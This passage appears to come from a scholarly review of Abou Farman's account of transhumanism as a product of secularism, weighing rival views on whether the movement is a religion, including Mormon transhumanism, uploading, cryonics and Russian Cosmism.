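This is Huxley's self-aware universe with computers added. Huxley had taken much of his vision from a friend, the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought that Christ was guiding evolution towards a final union of humanity with God. According to an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Huxley expanded on Teilhard's ideas but thought they needed no religious narrative, and he presented a non-religious version in a 1951 lecture. His version kept the idea that evolution has a direction. This history is awkward for Farman's argument from loss. Huxley was a secular thinker looking for a cosmic purpose, as the argument predicts, but he found one already worked out in a Christian source.

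CASTAC's *Transhumanism, Tragic Humanism, and The View From Nowhere* suggests why an atheist might want the universe to be heading somewhere. Secular humanists often say that death gives life meaning because mortal people have to choose what to do with limited time. The post calls this a fairytale, no better than the one about eternal life, and argues that in any case it fails once we consider extinction. One person's death can mean something to those who remain, but after extinction no one would be left to ask what it was all for. Transhumanists worry a great deal about extinction, and a destiny for intelligence in general would give human effort a point even if human beings did not last.

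In a 2002 paper, Bostrom included among existential risks the case in which "the potential of humankind to develop into posthumanity is permanently thwarted", even if human life continues. By this definition, it would be a catastrophe if people lived for another million years in peace and reasonable health but had permanently lost the ability to become posthuman. Farman calls it paradoxical to describe such a future as a risk to humanity, and concludes that Bostrom values a posthuman form of life over human beings.

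That conclusion is a little hasty. The title of Bostrom's later essay, "Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up", suggests that posthumans would once have been human. If posthumans are people who have become healthier and more capable, then the loss in the million-year example is a loss to human beings, who never became what they might have been. Farman's criticism works better against another scenario he finds in Bostrom and Kurzweil, in which machines take over and humans become obsolete.

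The word "purpose" raises a similar difficulty. Kurzweil's forecast that civilization will turn matter into computers could be true in a universe without a purpose, just as ivy can cover a house that wasn't built for it. Farman reads Kurzweil as saying that intelligence is the purpose of the universe. But in his talk, Prisco quotes the end of Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes the fate of the universe as "a decision yet to be made". Kurzweil seems to want that fate to be both destined and open to decision, and so inherits Huxley's unresolved tension between human responsibility and a cosmic plan.

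Such language has spread beyond the movement. In 2011 Farman pointed to a NASA publication that argued for a "cosmic consciousness" and connected human destiny with the cosmos. Bainbridge, while at the National Science Foundation, organized a government-sponsored conference on combining nanotechnology and biotechnology with the information and cognitive sciences.

### The breaks with materialism and humanism

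Farman thinks this cosmology takes transhumanists outside the materialism they started from. In the usual secular picture, matter is inert and mind exists only in certain brains. If everything consists of information, there is a continuum from stones to people, and a machine or even a cloud of dust could in principle become intelligent. The CASTAC post describes this as an almost panpsychic merging of mind and matter (panpsychism is the view that mind is present throughout nature). Whether this breaks with materialism depends on how much a transhumanist claims. Merkle's criterion of death requires only ordinary materialism, but the claim that the universe itself is working towards intelligence goes beyond physics.

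The break with humanism is clearer. Humanism, as Farman describes it, holds that reason sets human beings apart from the rest of nature, that they are free to make their own laws, and that no fixed destiny awaits them. Transhumanists deny that intelligence belongs only to humans. Ettinger was suggesting as early as the 1960s that people might need rules of conduct for dealing with dolphins, robots and extraterrestrials. Cybernetics had prepared the way by treating all behaviour as feedback, so that a thermostat could count as self-aware on some level. If history is heading for superintelligence, it does have a destination, and humans may have no part in it.

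Other scholars, among them Cary Wolfe, see transhumanism as humanism taken to extremes. Transhumanists often claim the Enlightenment as their heritage and name the Marquis de Condorcet, who in the 1790s foresaw endless human progress, as a forerunner. Farman acknowledges that they make both claims, but in his view transhumanists hope to improve life by rearranging molecules, whereas Condorcet's generation hoped to do it by rearranging society.

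### Whose intelligence?

Farman objects that transhumanists began to broaden the idea of mind and then narrowed it again, valuing only the kind of intelligence that a computer can capture. In the encyclopedia entry he cites Andrew Pickering, a historian of cybernetics, who thinks that meditation and psychedelic experiments develop powers of the brain that computing neglects. Farman also sees a loop in which people learn from computers to behave in a computational way and then come to value that behaviour. He does not want transhumanists to return to secular materialism. In the reply to Langford, he describes consciousness as a separate realm, "a radiation mesh" in which many beings take part to different degrees, an idea inspired by his Shipibo colleagues.

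Transhumanists could answer that they do not leave out the rest of mental life, since Kurzweil's list of what will spread through the universe includes creativity, beauty and the ability to love. But Kurzweil includes love because he believes machines can have it. Farman objects to making that a condition for inclusion, so adding more virtues to the list would not answer him.

Farman's other criticism is about who is supposed to benefit. He writes that the movement's "humanity" consists in practice of white Americans and other Western-educated city dwellers. Its dominant politics are free-market Silicon Valley politics, and it rarely discusses racism, colonialism or class. Although it speaks against the state, it is close to American power: Kurzweil has worked with NASA and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis to police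 and armed forces. Langford, in her account of the book, reports an even harsher judgement, that immortalism is the latest frontier of a colonialism rooted in white supremacy.

The evidence for the link with money and power is strong, but the picture of the membership needs adjusting, since fewer than half of the respondents to the WTA's survey in 2004 and 2005 lived in the United States. A few rich men in California can still set the priorities of a movement with members in many countries, and Farman's argument is more convincing if it is about those men.

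The sociologist James Hughes, a former president of the WTA, has objected to such generalizations. Farman reports that Hughes stresses the distance between the Silicon Valley billionaires and a socially progressive transhumanism, which would combine individual liberty with democratic regulation. Several examples support his objection. Rothblatt connects transhumanism with transgender rights and the freedom to choose one's own form. Philip Butler has proposed a Black transhuman liberation theology, and there are also anarchist versions of transhumanism. Steinhoff and Kjøsen edited an issue of a Marxist journal on whether there could be a Marxist transhumanism. They quote the movement's definition of itself, which includes making the new technologies "widely available".

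Farman acknowledges this variety but replies that the libertarians dominate. He is probably right about who pays for the research, though this criticizes the movement's backers more than its ideas. Hughes's reply is also incomplete, because a public health service that offered everyone free uploading would address the complaint about inequality but would still preserve only what a computer could hold.

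### Headsets, games and uploads

*Spiritual Cyborg* (Farman, Eke and Scarlett, 2024) later extends Farman's argument beyond the transhumanist movement, comparing virtual reality, gaming and mind uploading in Europe, the United States and Japan. People give these technologies spiritual meaning, which widens what counts as spiritual. But researchers also use them to argue that all spiritual experience, including that of souls and gods, may only ever be in the brain. For example, a woman who feels herself float out of her body while wearing a headset might conclude that the self can leave the body, while a neuroscientist watching her might conclude that out-of-body experiences have only ever happened in the brain.

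Farman and his co-authors do not treat either of these people as confused. They call the three technologies sites of "ontological opportunity", where people can remake their experience of having or not having a body and change how they divide the real from the virtual. Farman had already written about games in his 2013 e-flux essay, where he suggested that a character from *World of Warcraft*, whose every move the game records, might carry on its relationships after the player's death. "Mind out of Place" argues that secularism produces spirituality by drawing boundaries it cannot maintain, while the later article emphasizes the chance that technology gives people to redraw them. This extends the argument to millions of people who have never heard of transhumanism. Uploading fits the comparison less well, though, because players and headset users can describe what they felt, while everyone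 who talks about being uploaded is describing what they expect.

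## Is transhumanism a religion? Farman's answer and its rivals

In the abstract of "Mind out of Place", Farman asks about "new formations and subjectivities, new allegiances and attractions" rather than whether transhumanism is a religion. By subjectivities he means, roughly, how people come to understand themselves. His encyclopedia entry gives the example of informatic selves, people who understand themselves through devices and programs that record their movements, choices and bodily states. A mild example is a man who trusts his watch over his own tiredness to tell him how well he slept, and deciding whether to call him religious would not explain that trust.

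In a passage from *On Not Dying* that Langford quotes, Farman does distance himself from the narrower claim that secularism contains "a repressed and hidden religiosity," and he insists that secularism has its own tradition and logic. In a review of the book for Public Books, Jon Bialecki compares this view to adverse possession, the legal rule by which someone who occupies empty land for long enough comes to own it. In this comparison, secularism removed religion from the questions of death and cosmic purpose and transhumanists took them up, but dealing with the same questions does not make transhumanism a religion in disguise.

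Farman gives no general definition of religion. Bialecki (2025), in *The Mormon Archive's First Ten Thousand Years*, notes that Farman treats it as a local category with a history, not as something that exists in every time and place. Most of his rivals do define religion, and their definitions largely determine whether they count transhumanism as one.

### A faith in secular form

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and popular culture, calls the most futuristic wing of the movement "Apocalyptic AI". *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (Tirosh-Samuelson, 2012) describes how he compares it to ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The ancient writers felt alienated from the world as it was and hoped for a complete break with it. Kurzweil and Moravec, in Geraci's view, feel alienated from the human body and expect purified virtual bodies in cyberspace. In Moravec's forecast,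 people upload their minds and machines look after them, until the machines tire of the job and spread out to turn the universe into an "extended thinking entity". Evolution, rather than God, guarantees the outcome.

Geraci also makes the much broader claim that transhumanism is "a pervasive religious system in modern life". His evidence includes video games, which let players become more than they were. But he reports that almost all the games' designers doubt transhumanist predictions. It is odd to count them as part of a religious system because their games let players leave their bodies on screen, when they doubt that anyone will do so in life. The comparison with religion works much better for Moravec and Kurzweil, who believe what they predict.

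Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, is more explicit about definitions. She writes that world religions share at least some of these features: belief in supernatural beings, a distinction between sacred and profane, rituals, a moral code, religious feelings, prayer, and a comprehensive worldview with a way of life and a group to promote it. Most of the features she finds in transhumanism are not on this list. Transhumanists pursue perfection, want to end sickness and poverty, believe that history moves forward, and hope to transcend the present human condition. She expects them to develop rituals "eventually", which suggests that they had few in 2012. They do have a worldview and a moral vision, but so did communists, and she remarks that Huxley's program had much in common with communism. A definition broad enough to include both is legitimate, but we learn little about transhumanism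 in particular by applying it.

She also likens the movement to the small groups that scholars call new religious movements. These nearly always form around a charismatic leader and risk falling apart when the leader dies. Kurzweil has admirers who see him as such a leader, but the movement has had several prominent figures, and it kept growing after FM-2030 died and was cryopreserved in 2000.

Tirosh-Samuelson limits her thesis, which makes it more believable. She calls the part of transhumanism that aims to enhance people now "straightforwardly secular" and finds the religious themes in the part that looks forward to immortality in computers. Farman also finds spirituality there, so they disagree mainly about where it came from. Tirosh-Samuelson draws on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who traces Kurzweil's vision to Hegel. Hegel, who had studied at a Lutheran seminary, turned the Christian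 doctrine of the Incarnation into a history in which Spirit becomes conscious of itself through humanity. Replacing Spirit with information gives something close to informatic cosmology, but showing that Kurzweil inherited the idea would take evidence about what he and his teachers read.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Transhumanism: A Religion without Religion*, Sherbert (2024) argues that Tirosh-Samuelson does not go far enough, because she overlooks the possibility that secularism is itself a religious idea. Sherbert follows the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that a secularized concept remains religious. Derrida's example was sovereignty, the absolute power that people ascribed first to God, then to kings who ruled in God's name, and finally to the citizens of a democracy. He thought something sacred remained at each step. Sherbert thinks religion changes too much for a fixed definition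 and that the word favours Christianity. He looks instead for structures that transhumanists have taken over from Christianity without noticing, such as sacrifice, the sacredness of human life, the human being as God, and the expectation of a messiah. Kurzweil's singularity, which is supposed to arrive by 2045 and free people from their bodies, has the messiah's role.

The sovereignty example also shows the weakness of this approach. Voters may exercise a power once ascribed to God, but calling an election religious does not help explain its result. If every secular Western idea remains religious, then transhumanism is religious, but parliaments and human rights are too. Sherbert sees the danger and repeats the philosopher John Caputo's warning against reducing capitalism to Protestantism. Sherbert's most useful criticism is that Kurzweil discourages people from deciding whether they want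 the singularity by presenting it as inevitable. This criticism does not depend on calling transhumanism religious, because a forecaster whose ideas had no religious origins could do the same.

Sherbert and Farman agree that the religious and the secular are not simple opposites, but they differ over which produces which. Sherbert argues that Christianity produced the secular and lives on inside it, while Farman argues that secularism keeps producing new religion. The history of the word "transhumanism" gives Sherbert some support. He cites the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner, who found it in the work of W. D. Lighthall in 1941, sixteen years before the essay in which Huxley supposedly coined it. Cole-Turner traces Lighthall's word back to Dante and from there to the letters of St Paul. This corrects Farman's account of the word but has less bearing on his account of the movement, since Ettinger's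 readers could want to be frozen without drawing on St Paul.

### Is information supernatural?

Most of these resemblances would not count under a stricter definition. In a 2020 essay, the philosopher Boris Rähme argues that followers of a religion must believe in supernatural entities or in impersonal processes with a moral purpose. He finds neither belief in most transhumanist writing, so he classifies transhumanism as a secular ideology. But the second criterion leaves some room for argument, because the universe Kurzweil describes, which becomes better as it develops towards intelligence, looks rather like an impersonal process with a moral purpose. Kurzweil's transhumanism might therefore qualify as a religion, while that of someone who only wants better drugs for memory would not.

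Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, think uploading brings the supernatural back even for people who reject it. They argue that uploaders treat the world of information as a separate realm, opposed to the physical world and better than it. They compare this to gnosticism, a family of ancient teachings in which divine sparks are trapped in matter and the wise learn to release them. An uploader likewise wants to release a pattern of information from a soft, forgetful and mortal body.

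Belief in information does not by itself lead to belief in uploading. Burdett and Leung contrast the uploaders with Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who also thinks that reality is fundamentally informational and that a person is a packet of information. For Floridi, though, the "infosphere" is the world we already live in, understood as information, so nobody could upload a mind to it. He thinks that every entity has some value of its own as part of the infosphere, and he dismisses much of transhumanism as "fanciful and fictional claims".

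Burdett and Leung say that transhumanists strip information of purpose, whereas Farman says that informatic cosmology gives the universe a purpose. Both can be right, because Kurzweil calls ordinary matter "dumb" until intelligence has reorganized it. In his scheme, a tree has no purpose of its own even though the universe has one.

"Supernatural" is still too strong a description of what most uploaders believe, since an upload, unlike a soul in heaven, would stop if the power failed. Burdett and Leung's argument works better as a criticism of how uploaders value the body. They treat it as a poor container for something precious, an attitude that doesn't require belief in another world.

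### Religion as experience

Another approach defines religion by experience rather than doctrine. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the American philosopher William James defined religion as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in relation to "whatever they may consider the divine". He put mystical experience at its centre and gave it four marks. Such an experience is impossible to put into words, seems to teach the person something, soon passes, and feels as if a greater power has taken hold. James judged these states by their effects on a person's life rather than their causes, and he took his own experience with nitrous oxide seriously.

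By that standard, a drug or a virtual reality headset could produce a genuine religious experience, and so might a hospital. In *Machines for Making Gods*, Bialecki's 2022 book on Mormon transhumanists, a woman recalls an emergency during childbirth. She lay connected to the machines, listening to them hum, and felt grateful to them for her own life and her son's. If she felt in the presence of something larger that was saving her, James would probably have been interested.

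James takes seriously what people report about themselves, which Geraci and Sherbert tend to override. But his approach does not show that transhumanism is a religion. The woman in the hospital was already a Mormon, and a headset could give the same experience to someone who thinks uploading is nonsense. Researchers would need to ask secular transhumanists whether they have such experiences and whether the experiences are connected to their transhumanism, and nobody seems to have done so systematically. Such experiences may well be too rare among them to support a case based on James, because the Extropians wanted control over biology, the brain and matter, while James's mystics describe giving up control.

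### The Mormon comparison

Farman objects in general to the claim that transhumanism is essentially a religion. In the encyclopedia entry, Farman writes that Geraci's approach does not account for the new forms, technologies, philosophies and kinds of person that transhumanism produces. Bialecki adds that there is something cruel about telling people who reject religion that they have one without knowing it. Neither point refutes Geraci, because people do misdescribe themselves, and a thing can be both new and religious, as Mormonism was in 1830. Farman's objection does show that the label leaves out a good deal.

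Bialecki's 2025 article offers a better test. If secular transhumanism were already a religion in all but name, adding a real religion to it should change little, whereas if Farman is right, the difference should be visible. Bialecki studies the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which fourteen people founded in 2006. Most were Brigham Young University graduates who had studied subjects such as philosophy and music and ended up working in Utah's technology industry. By 2020 the association had more than a thousand members.

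In Mormonism, a living volunteer can be baptized on behalf of a dead ancestor, who remains free to refuse the baptism. Joseph Smith, who founded the religion, ruled that such a baptism is valid only if a recorder witnesses it and writes it down, because the written record takes effect in heaven. The church now runs a database of some eight billion names. It keeps the original microfilm in a vault inside a granite mountain near Salt Lake City, which a church publication described in 1979 as the place where a billion people "live". Mormon doctrine also holds that everything is material, including spirit and the body of God.

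Bialecki finds the same respect for records and matter in what Mormon transhumanists expect from technology. Some imagine using genealogical and genetic data to simulate their ancestors. They would regard the simulation as the ancestor and, unlike other immortalists, rarely worry that it might be only a copy. Many Mormon transhumanists also plan to be frozen. More than once, members told Bialecki that a rebuilt body would probably include some material from the frozen one. The material would not be technically necessary, but it would give the revived person a sense of "continuity" with the old body.

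Secular transhumanists seldom talk like this. Most do not make raising the dead in general a priority. Kurzweil has collected his late father's papers and music in the hope of recreating him, but has mixed feelings about doing the same for his mother. Bialecki knows of no secular transhumanist who wants pieces of the old body in the new one. The contempt for matter that Burdett and Leung describe therefore seems weaker among these believers than among secular transhumanists.

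The comparison supports Farman, but religions also differ from each other. Catholicism and Buddhism differ on rebirth, yet both are religions. Mormons are unusually attached to both matter and records, so the contrast might show only how secular transhumanism differs from Mormonism, not that it isn't a religion. Bialecki allows for this when he concludes that secular transhumanism is either not a religion or a religion like no other.

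Bialecki's earlier CASTAC post, *Gods, AIs, and Mormon Transhumanism*, describes a disagreement among religious transhumanists. Kurzweil had predicted that people would be able to have sex with simulated celebrities. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor who helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association, worried mostly about the users, who might make an idol of the simulation and neglect God and other people. Mormon transhumanists worried more about the simulated celebrity, and nearly all of them agreed that it would have rights if it were conscious.

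Bialecki explains this by the Mormon teaching that God was once as human beings are now, and that human beings may become gods. Many members also take seriously the idea that our own world is a simulation. If it is, the simulated celebrity has much the same relation to her user as the user has to God. This plausibly explains why Mormons agree on the point, but others have reached the same conclusion without Mormon theology, including the audience that cheered the verdict at Terasem's mock trial.

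Humanity+ once ended its affiliation with the Mormon association, allegedly because the association was religious, and restored the affiliation after a change of leadership. Cannon, a former president of the association, in turn regards secular transhumanism as a "misrecognized religion", a faith whose members do not see it as one. Tirosh-Samuelson makes a similar claim as a criticism, but Cannon's version is closer to an invitation. Farman cannot drop the question of whether transhumanism is a religion, because his subjects keep asking it and have used the answer to decide who belongs. But his approach lets him study the dispute without settling it.

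### Objections to Farman's account

In *After, and Before, Anthropos*, Bialecki sets Farman's thesis against the many transhumanist groups with religious trappings, including Terasem, the Turing Church and the Church of Perpetual Life. The first two do little to weaken the thesis, since their founders borrowed from a secular theory of what religion is for. People Unlimited, an immortalist group that Bialecki mentions in the 2025 article, is harder to reconcile with it. The group draws on New Thought, a movement that began in nineteenth-century America and taught that the mind can heal the body. Like the Mormons, members of People Unlimited already had a spiritual tradition to work with, so Farman's mechanism explains some transhumanist groups and not others.

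Bialecki also considers the objection that the wish for immortality is far older than secularism, since the hero of the *Epic of Gilgamesh* sought it some four thousand years ago. Bialecki replies that an ancestor of the modern wish is not the same thing as the modern wish. Gilgamesh travelled to the ends of the earth to question a man whom the gods had made immortal, whereas a cryonicist signs a contract, names the storage company as the beneficiary of a life insurance policy and carries on with ordinary life. The reply is a good one, and it also applies to anyone who infers that transhumanism is Christian from its Christian ancestry. But it leaves Farman with the more modest claim that secularism may have given the wish for immortality its present form, and removed some of the older ways of satisfying it, without having created the wish.

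Langford's objection goes deeper because it questions what Farman and the immortalists both take for granted. She argues that the idea of a separable mind comes from religions with gods outside the world. If a pantheist or animist view had shaped secularism instead, she thinks, people might ask what a person turns into at death rather than whether the person ends or continues. A body that decays and feeds a tree would be one ordinary change among many, and there would be nothing to prevent by freezing it. Langford asks why secular people cannot simply enjoy having taken part for a while in an inventive universe.

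She applies the same reasoning to the word "religion". On her account, the category depends on separating spirit from matter. Once matter is no longer soulless, the notion of an immaterial spirit is unnecessary, and it becomes unclear what makes one worldview religious and another not. This counts against Farman's claim that secularism has its own tradition and logic, since that tradition would have begun with a theological idea. It counts even more against a definition such as Rähme's, which needs a boundary between natural and supernatural.

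The Mormons are a problem for Langford, however. They believe that God has a body and lives somewhere inside the universe, and that spirit is a refined kind of matter. Yet few people care more about living for ever as particular persons and meeting their families again. That hope evidently does not require a god outside the world, although Mormonism grew out of Protestantism and may have inherited the hope from it. Langford's alternative would also disappoint many of the people she discusses. A woman who has herself frozen because she wants to see her great-grandchildren will not feel that a tree fulfils that wish. Langford allows that her disagreement with Farman may be mostly one of emphasis, and she praises his criticism of the immortalists' politics. Her objection weakens his history of secularism more than his description of the people he met.

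Anya Bernstein's research in Russia tests how widely that description applies. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century librarian, called the scientific resurrection of all past generations humanity's "common task". His followers developed Cosmism, a school of thought that survived Soviet attempts to suppress it and still influences Russian work on cryonics and ageing. Some of Bernstein's subjects embrace religion, some acknowledge its influence without calling themselves religious, and others reject it. The Orthodox clergy strongly disapprove of cryonics. Many of her subjects also want a distinctly Russian project that would restore the scientific prestige of the Sputnik years.

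Farman traces American transhumanism to the loss of the afterlife and cosmic purpose under secularism, but Fedorov had lost neither. He was an Orthodox Christian who wanted to use science to achieve what his faith promised, and he wrote decades before the Soviet state tried to impose atheism. This kind of loss therefore cannot be the only reason people seek a technological afterlife. It may explain why some Russians returned to Fedorov after seventy years of official materialism, but showing this would require evidence about what drew them to him.

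Farman's approach fits the Russian case better than his explanation does. If religion and the secular are local categories, we would expect them to combine differently in Moscow and in California, and Bialecki doubts that "secular" is even the right word for Cosmism. But the approach is compatible with any combination, so it does not predict which one will appear. Farman's explanation is more specific and could therefore be refuted, but so far the evidence for it comes from Americans.
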